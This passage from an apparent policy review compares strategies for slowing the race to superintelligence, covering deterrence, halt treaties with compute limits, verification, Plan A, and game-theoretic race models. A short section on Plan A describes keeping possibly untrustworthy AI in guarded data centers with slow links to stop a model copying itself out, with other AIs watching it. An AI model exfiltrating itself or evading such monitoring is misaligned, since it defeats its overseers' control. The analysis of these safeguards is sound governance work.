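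Supporters of MAIM therefore want countries to deliberately leave their AI projects open to attack. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, scatter and reinforce its own, keep up with its rivals, and prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller's plan for riding out a rival's head start also calls for a more resilient AI industry. Resilience deters attacks because nobody has a good reason to start one that can't achieve much.

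Mazarr's strategy depends on a gradual takeoff. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to improve some fields much sooner than others, so that no country gets a chance to dominate the rest. In that case, rivals can tolerate projects they can't attack. If takeoff is fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage, protecting its projects from attack could force its rivals to choose between giving in and going to war. Mazarr thinks leaders will probably recognize that progress is gradual, but he admits they might act rashly if they came to believe otherwise.

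### Will such a standoff happen?

Delaney estimated a chance of about 25 percent that Chinese threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would act if it expected this, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if China acted.

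Readers of Delaney's review disagreed about how likely China was to resort to sabotage. One thought China was almost certain to try cyberattacks and other mild forms of sabotage, and put the overall chance at about 60 percent, but considered extreme attacks much less likely. Another doubted that China's leaders would ever be confident enough of losing power to risk a war, because their advisers and technology companies could always tell them that China was only slightly behind.

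Whether such a standoff would be good depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares a nuclear war that starts with sabotage, a slowdown that both countries accept, and an American race that nobody interrupts. Someone who thinks developers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a long delay might accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who expects developers to succeed without one, or who considers nuclear war especially terrible, would be less willing.

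The United States would be more likely to back down if China also slowed its own AI development. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China kept racing while it sabotaged American projects. The standoff would also last only if each country could check that the other wasn't secretly preparing to break out. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could dismantle data centers and chip factories to make a breakout take longer, much as they destroyed warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if AI can already do AI research, a breakout might be very quick even with few chips, and countries might have to delete their most capable systems. Nobody yet has a good way to prove that they have deleted every copy.

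## What must be true for a coordinated halt or slowdown to work?

Under MAIM, governments hold back because they fear an attack. They could also agree to hold back and send inspectors to catch anyone who cheats. Some proposals would stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, while others would let it continue at a pace each side can check. In both cases, the agreement has to last until the research needed to make superintelligence safe is finished.

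### What a halt would forbid

Barnett and Scher separate the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do so. They call the ability an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring technology that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. A government could help build one without believing that AI might cause human extinction, because the same tools would help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Building it would probably take months or more, so Barnett and Scher want governments to start before deciding whether to use it.

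Six months later, their institute published a detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
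- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, developers don't need permission.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would look for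 existing chips by following supply chains, monitoring electricity use, making surprise inspections and encouraging whistleblowers.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

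The coalition would use export controls against countries that refused to join, then diplomacy and sanctions, and finally other ways of disrupting their projects. A halt therefore still relies partly on threats, although most of the world would make them together against a few violators.

The halt would end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a closely monitored global project was ready to proceed. Barnett and Scher leave the design of that project for later, and they admit that a halt is not a complete strategy.

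### Why MIRI thinks nothing less would work

The case for a halt begins with the belief that alignment is very hard and might take decades. Scher and colleagues don't expect AI to reliably speed up the work, because early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy, and building more capable ones increases the danger. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Someone who expects alignment to take six months has much less reason to want a halt, because the leader might have time to solve it before rivals catch up.

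MIRI thinks a halt would need to last decades, and that no realistic lead is that long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover every country that could build frontier AI.

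Takeoff speed affects when the halt should begin. Scher and colleagues think AI that can do AI research might lead to superintelligence in months or a few years. Nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one, so they would stop well before then. Stopping later is also harder, because once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

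They also doubt that better defenses could replace a halt, because some would come too late and some weapons may never have a good defense. Finally, this kind of halt depends on frontier training needing thousands of specialized chips, which governments can find.

Barnett and Scher rate a halt as having a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, and a medium risk of locking in a bad regime. They rate an American national project as high on all of these risks except misuse. The comparison favors the halt because they assume the halt succeeds. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but they don't raise any of the risk ratings to account for it.

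### How Plan A would control the pace

In the scenario *AI 2040*, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how the agreement is supposed to work even if each side is trying to cheat.

The two governments first take control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. Then they find the existing chips and move almost all of them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Alexander says it would take one or two years to develop the equipment for monitoring what the chips are doing.

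*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One possible system combines special-purpose hardware in each data center with a separate facility that both sides trust, where they could check confidential information without revealing it. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of verification hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

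The cost is therefore small by the industry's standards, but preparation could take too long. If takeoff lasts a year and verification takes two years to prepare, governments that start preparing when takeoff begins will be too late unless they stop development while they build the equipment. Plan A begins with a pause of about a year.

After that, existing companies may train more capable models up to a ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. The countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. For the next several years, huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. Because the systems might not be trustworthy, companies keep them in guarded data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious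 to people. Alexander admits that these precautions wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

Companies must also publish their research. If everyone learns about a better algorithm as soon as one company finds it, that company gains less by racing to be first. Publishing also lets more companies and countries keep up with the frontier, which makes it harder for one of them to take control.

If the deal fails, each country can destroy the other's AI chips, for example by bombing data centers that the other has deliberately built within reach or by using shutdown mechanisms in the chips. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The group wants it partly because a collapse of the deal would otherwise leave both countries with enough chips to restart the race much faster.

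### Could a country hide enough chips?

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly by looking for large data centers and following chip companies' sales records. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare.

Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. A country that hides 1.5 percent of its chips hides 15,000 if it has a million and 1.5 million if it has 100 million. So the longer governments wait to sign a deal while chip stocks grow, the more chips a cheating country could hide from equally good investigators.

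Alexander also reports the group's calculation that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, mainly because it would have so few chips. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research, so the rest of the world has about 200 times the secret project's computing power for research.

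Better algorithms could make up for this disadvantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, and the secret project learned about every improvement, in less than five years it could train a model that would have needed 200 times as many chips at the start. If each threefold improvement took two years instead of one, this would take almost ten years. This is only a rough check, because the others would be advancing too, so matching their starting point wouldn't give the project a decisive advantage. But it suggests that "more than ten years" is plausible only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they have until now.

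The AI Futures Project wants most progress under Plan A to come from adding chips, which a secret project can't easily get. Publishing all research works against that goal because the secret project can read it. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company publishes early results on AI that keeps learning while it works, and people around the world worry that secret projects will benefit.

A secret project might also have to smuggle in replacement chips. A reader of the group's announcement thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, much of the hidden stock would fail before the ten years were over.

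### What if dangerous AI needs few chips?

Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps in algorithms than about steady improvement, which gives governments some warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven, which they count as roughly two years of progress at once. Entirely different approaches to AI might need much less computing power.

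Even without such a jump, the treaty's limits would become too loose. Today, 16 H100s would take about four years to do the largest training run the treaty allows. After three years of improvement at the usual rate, they could train an equally capable model in less than two months. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limits until it was monitoring ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it could be done. So they want to restrict research, which they normally think is a bad idea.

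MIRI would restrict the most important research, whereas Plan A would publish it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A leaves out the most effective way to slow AI down, punishing researchers for spreading advances. The reader gave the example of military radar, on which the United States has restricted what experts may publish since the Second World War. The AI Futures Project replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but that it was open to the rules if they had enough political support.

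Secrecy would also be a weak safeguard if American and Chinese officials both knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, because each government could run it without the other finding out. Limits on chips would no longer help, and the agreement would last only as long as both governments were too afraid of the technology to use it.

How likely this is depends on whether researchers can find such algorithms without large experiments. Another reader thought that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on computing power. If so, limiting chips would also slow the research, and a halt could last much longer.

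Regulators might struggle to slow progress in algorithms in any other way. A third reader imagined an American agency with 200 employees that suspects an Indian company of leaving details out of a published paper. The agency is also handling complaints about biased models and a floating data center that harms fish. By the time it has talked to the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and the United States have already copied the method. This reader guessed that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, but was much more confident that governments could control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

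One of the people behind Plan A conceded part of this argument in a podcast, agreeing that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mostly on regulation because transparency can't be trusted to do enough on its own.

### Will the agreement last long enough?

An agreement buys enough time for alignment only if

time needed for alignment < the shortest of three times: how long the deal lasts, how long a secret project needs, and how long dangerous AI requires hardware that inspectors can find

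Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent risk that the deal would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. If the risk were 37.5 percent in every five-year period, an agreement would probably fail within ten years. The table compares this with a much more stable agreement.

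| Time needed for alignment | Chance the deal still works if the risk is 37.5% every five years | Chance if the risk is 10% every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 63% | 90% |
| 10 years | 39% | 81% |
| 20 years | 15% | 66% |
| 30 years | 6% | 53% |

In reality, the risk would change over time, perhaps falling as inspectors gained experience or rising after an election. But if alignment takes 30 years, an agreement as fragile as the author expects would almost certainly not last long enough.

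This fragility is the main reason the group prefers Plan A to Plan S, the full shutdown. In the version of Plan S that the same author finds most attractive, governments halt progress for at least three to five years and then resume it much more slowly than under Plan A. If either deal collapsed after three years, researchers would have spent that time working with increasingly capable AI under Plan A, but only with the AI they already had under Plan S. The author also guesses that Plan S would be more likely to collapse, because it would delay technologies that could make cheating harder. If collapse were unlikely, the author would consider the plans about equally good, and Plan S might be better.

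Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the extra help would be worth much. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares says that people using AI to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is likely to be that modern methods can't safely lead to superintelligence, and that people would push ahead instead of accepting it. Yet he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

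Plan S is also simpler. A shutdown requires governments to enforce a ban on training new models, while Plan A requires them to decide repeatedly whether the next model is safe, and one bad decision could be fatal. The author who prefers Plan A accepts this point. The choice therefore depends partly on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad when an AI has done most of it. If they can, three years of Plan A may be worth much more than three years of waiting. Otherwise, Plan A brings the danger closer without progress toward a solution.

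Governments could also make a collapse of the deal less dangerous. One reader suggested destroying many of the existing chips, the chip factories, and the machines that print circuits onto silicon. If the deal then failed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, which they could use to negotiate a new deal. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. Hiding 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage when the world has hundreds of millions, but it might give a large one if almost all the others were gone. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project, and that governments serious enough to destroy their own factories would bomb it.

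Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the industry. They chose to leave existing chips in use so that people could keep the benefits of current AI, but this means a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly.

### Who would settle disagreements?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan explains how each country could destroy the other's chips but not how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. In the 2031 episode, Chinese regulators think AI that learns on the job is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

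International agreements usually include a better way to settle disputes. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a procedure that is supposed to keep the stronger country from getting its way. Without such a procedure, a government might refuse to give a rival power over its economy. The critique suggests that Plan A has none because any tie-breaking rule acceptable to the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

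One of Plan A's authors replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that openness and mutual vulnerability would be a big improvement even without one. That may be true once both countries have joined, but it doesn't give either a reason to sign.

MIRI's treaty has a similar weakness, because at first the United States and China would be the only members of its governing council and could deadlock. Early in a halt, a deadlock would do less harm than under Plan A, where every increase in the ceiling needs a new agreement and a country that loses patience may be tempted to go ahead alone. Under MIRI's treaty, large training runs would remain illegal while the members argued. But if algorithms later improved and the council couldn't agree to lower the limits, the treaty would slowly stop working.

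The power to destroy each other's chips creates more reasons for distrust. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips, even if nobody had broken the deal. Chinese leaders might also worry about an unstable American president.

A country could also prepare to survive the destruction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a cheating country that secretly disables the shutdown mechanisms in its chips, disrupts enemy military operations and flies in troops to defend its data centers. To prevent this, the agreement could keep each country's armed forces away from its own data centers. But the arrangement gets harder to maintain when a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centers within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's chips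 by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

### Would the United States and China sign?

In *AI 2040*, China agrees to a deal because it is behind and expects to fall further behind. The critique argues that Chinese leaders probably would not see it that way, because China is about eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies. A rising power may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat, even if it does. The author who replied accepts that this would weaken China's reasons for signing, but adds that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

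A deal is difficult because the United States and China have to want it at the same time. Some of the commentators Mowshowitz cites expect China to accept equality with the United States but not permanent inferiority, while the United States insists on staying ahead. If they are right, there may be no terms that both would accept. Mowshowitz replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until governments signed them. A small or uncertain lead might make a deal easier to reach, because each country could imagine losing.

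Citizens may also distrust the agreement. Under Plan A, governments could monitor most of what people ask AI systems to do, and the critique expects almost everything important to pass through those systems. Companies' guarantee to keep no record of consumers' requests would cover only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, a tiny fraction of total computing power. The author replied that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, and that Plan A would still work if much more computing power were private. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring powers in their own treaty, but they think that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

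Both arguments depend on superintelligence being near. Mowshowitz says anyone who doesn't expect it soon should oppose Plan A, because its drawbacks would then be large and its benefits small. Buterin, who isn't sure what to expect, suggests that the two sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Skeptics could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen, and worried people because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anybody would keep the promise, since people have already rushed past several supposed red lines in AI. In a fast takeoff, such events might also come too late to leave time for verification.

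### Pacing without a treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't enough political support for their treaty and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to increase trust. Several proposals from 2026 are closer to these early stages than to a halt.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Like an Off Switch, these tools would make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to do so.

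In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

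A wait of two or three months would give evaluators time to find some problems in a new model, but it is very short compared with the ten years of Plan A or the decades that MIRI wants. Even so, if AI went through four generations on the way to superintelligence, the waits would add eight to 12 months in total. American companies have recently been seven to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the rule applied only to American companies, it could use up their whole lead.

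## What do formal models say about racing and restraint?

Critics of a halt often argue that no country would keep to one, because each would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence instead creates a trust dilemma, where each side would rather stop as long as the other does. If they are right, it may be enough to convince each country that its rival will stop too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to force or pay each country to stop.

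Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out which description is right, and when. These models show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they can't predict what governments will do.

### Cutting corners to win

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

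A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such enemies know each other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. It would do so, because a 40 percent chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, so that the follower could draw level only by taking no precautions at all. The leader then wins, with a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. A leader that was at least 1 ahead could be completely safe without being overtaken.

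The table gives the chance of a disaster when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams make a disaster more likely, and so, more surprisingly, does more knowledge. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to reduce safety. The order of the last two rows can change, though, since teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability when enmity is low and capability matters little.

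The teams in this model have to build AI and can choose only how carefully to do it. A disaster is also never worse for them than losing to their worst enemy, so taking risks looks better to them than it would to anyone worried about extinction. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the model leaves out why countries invest in the race. In their own model, two countries weigh the advantage of being first against the risks of hurrying. If the risks are larger, both may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

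### When is it in a country's interest to stop?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution, so its AI is completely safe if it wins. If a country that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance that nobody can control its superintelligence. The possible results for a country are:

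- It wins safely and gets 1.
- Its rival wins safely and it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything.
- Someone loses control of superintelligence, and both countries get −C.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, and σ is technological uncertainty. With no lead, P is 0.5. When the lead equals the uncertainty, P is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and when the lead is twice the uncertainty, P is about 0.88.

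A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ. If Δ and σ are both 0.1, this multiplier is about 4.5. Breaking a mutual pause then raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 73 to 92 percent and the follower's from 27 to 62 percent, so the follower gains much more.

Racing also has a cost, because 15 percent of a racing country's victories turn into catastrophes, each of which costs the country 1 + C. Roussel and colleagues compare the cost with the gain to find how large C must be before a country prefers to pause. If L is the country's own chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, it pauses when

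C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) / 0.15 − 1, if its rival pauses

C ≥ 0.85 × W × L × (e^B − 1) / 0.15 − 1, if its rival races

If each side in the example considers winning 1 unit better than losing (W = 1) and a catastrophe C units worse than losing, the frontrunner will join a pause when C is at least 0.4, but the follower will join only when C is at least 2.8. The frontrunner will pause even if its rival keeps racing once C reaches 4.3, while the follower will do so only once C reaches 13.4.

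Repeating the calculation for other leads gives these ranges of C (σ is still 0.1 and W is 1):

| Lead (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The second range is the trust dilemma, in which each country will pause if it expects the other to and race if it doesn't. Roussel and colleagues call the third range "Subversion", because the follower takes advantage of a responsible frontrunner. This isn't the most dangerous case, because a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 still wins 62 percent of the time while pausing. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

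A larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Roussel and colleagues describe racing as dominant when the countries are nearly level, but in their equations level countries can keep a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, a lower threshold than for either of the other leads in the table. Level countries might also both keep racing until C reaches 8.9, so a deal between equals requires the least fear of catastrophe but the most trust.

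Greater uncertainty generally makes pausing more attractive, because cutting corners improves a country's odds by less. If σ doubles to 0.2 while the lead stays at 0.1, a mutual pause becomes possible at 1.2 instead of 2.8 and certain at 1.4 instead of 4.3. But greater uncertainty can give a frontrunner slightly more reason to race if it was so far ahead that it was almost sure to win, because its victory becomes less likely.

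Everyone can stop racing more easily when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, with Δ and σ at 0.1, a mutual pause becomes possible at 1.7 and certain at 2.7. If W were 0, nobody would have a reason to race.

In the model, one of the two countries always ends up building superintelligence, and a country that pauses can still be the one to do it. A pause also removes all the danger, however hard alignment turns out to be. A pause in the model is therefore closer to a careful race than to the halt that MIRI wants. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it only makes the winner harder to predict.

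They argue that C, as governments perceive it, has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new national AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that people worry more than they used to, but we can't infer from it whether any government's C is closer to 1 or to 10. On these numbers, that difference determines whether a pause is possible.

### Will a rival notice, and will it stop?

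At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard. (Fudenberg is an economist at MIT and Koh is one at Columbia.)

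In one model, two equally advanced firms move forward at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Progress at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. If both firms stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and want to stop too. Competing firms can still take the technology further than a monopolist would.

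Fudenberg and Koh then add two problems. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival only after a delay, and each firm suspects that the other might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. The outcome depends on how much of it there is:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, rational firms might both stop at once, or they might race forever.
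- With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. If those odds are three times the minimum for high trust, the limit is one in nine.

Disaster is certain under low trust partly because the model assumes that the risk persists for as long as anyone is racing. If the race never ends, disaster eventually happens.

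Faster news can make things worse. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster per period, and firms discount future profits by about 10 percent. If a period is a year and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, each of three delays gives a different result.

When news takes an average of 3.3 years to arrive, rational firms can agree to stop on the same day. A firm that instead races on until it has proof that its rival has stopped might have to race for years, with a high risk of disaster. If current profits are worth 10 when both firms stop at once, waiting for proof is worth only 4.4. The firm would lose 5.6 by waiting if its rival is rational and save about 0.4 if its rival never stops. Stopping is slightly better even if there is only an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational.

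When news that a rival has stopped takes a year to arrive, waiting for proof is worth 6.9 to a firm. The firm now loses only 3.1 by waiting, which is too little to justify stopping first when its rival will probably never stop. Each firm therefore waits for the other, neither stops, and disaster is certain.

When news that one firm has stopped takes six months to reach its rival, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow. But the benefit is so small that two rational firms might still race forever with a probability of up to 97 percent. With instant news, the upper limit would be about 30 percent. Even instant news wouldn't help if each firm thought there was less than about a 5 percent chance that its rival was rational.

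The firms in this example need so little trust to stop racing because racing is so dangerous for them. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller would need more, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. A small improvement in detection may be worse than none.

The results also depend on the assumption that stopping removes the risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms' existing technology might cause a disaster at any time, even if they stop, a severe risk can't end the race unless the risk is growing. Firms already in great danger have little future to protect, so they care less about adding to that danger.

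### Slowing down instead of stopping

Real companies can slow down without stopping, and they can speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this by letting each of two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached, and the danger may increase with the gap. A firm that advances at speed g is "pacing".

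A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, which is smaller. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing lasts. Even two firms that trusted each other would earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing.
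- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. Pacing is stable.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and going beyond the safe level carries a 50 percent chance of disaster per period, a rate of about 0.7. If safety research moves at a fifth of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.8 and 1.6, and the firms race. At half their top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and either outcome is possible. At nine-tenths, they are 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing stops being stable. Besides solving technical problems, faster safety research therefore reduces the growth that firms give up by waiting for it.

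In this model, a firm that is ahead but not too far beyond the safe level uses up its whole lead. It waits until its rival and safety research have caught up, and then both firms pace. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting. The decision can also depend on a small difference in payoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival draws level. Slowing down would reduce its payoff by only 1.5 percent, but the leader races because slowing down wouldn't change what its rival does.

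Companies can also hide progress by keeping their best models internal. If those models stay secret for six months and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races can get ahead by three months of full-speed progress before its rival reacts. Pacing can survive any delay in detection if the danger is high enough, but when the danger is intermediate, it may last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

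So transparency helps here, although it could do harm in the two earlier models, because participants learn different things in each. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn who is ahead, which gives them reasons to take risks. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn that a rival has stopped, which can tempt each of them to wait for the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn that a rival has sped up, which makes cheating less advantageous. An inspection system should therefore report violations quickly while revealing as little as possible about which side is ahead.

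### What do the models assume about takeoff and attack?

None of the four models has separate variables for both takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance, and most have neither.

| Model | Lead | Takeoff speed | Attack and defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Difference between two random capabilities | Absent, since each team chooses only once | Absent |
| Roussel and colleagues | Δ | Part of W | Part of W |
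| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | None at the start | Fixed and equal for both firms | Absent |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | One firm may be ahead | Top speed fixed at 1, safety research at g | Absent |

Roussel and colleagues include in W how quickly a victory becomes a military advantage, so a faster takeoff should raise W. It should also raise Δ, because the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose C is 2 and σ is 0.1. In a slow takeoff with a Δ of 0.1 and a W of 0.7, both countries might pause if they trusted each other. If a faster takeoff raises Δ to 0.2 and W to 1, the frontrunner pauses but the follower races, and trust no longer helps.

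*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* supports the same conclusion if the danger beyond the safe level stays constant. If firms can go twice as fast but safety research can't, the cutoffs in the middle example rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 3, so a danger of 0.7 is no longer high enough to make pacing possible. But the danger might also rise with speed, which would have the opposite effect.

Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous break with earlier AI and assume that exactly one country develops it. A country that expects gradual progress, with several countries reaching each stage within months of one another, would have less reason to accept their conclusions.

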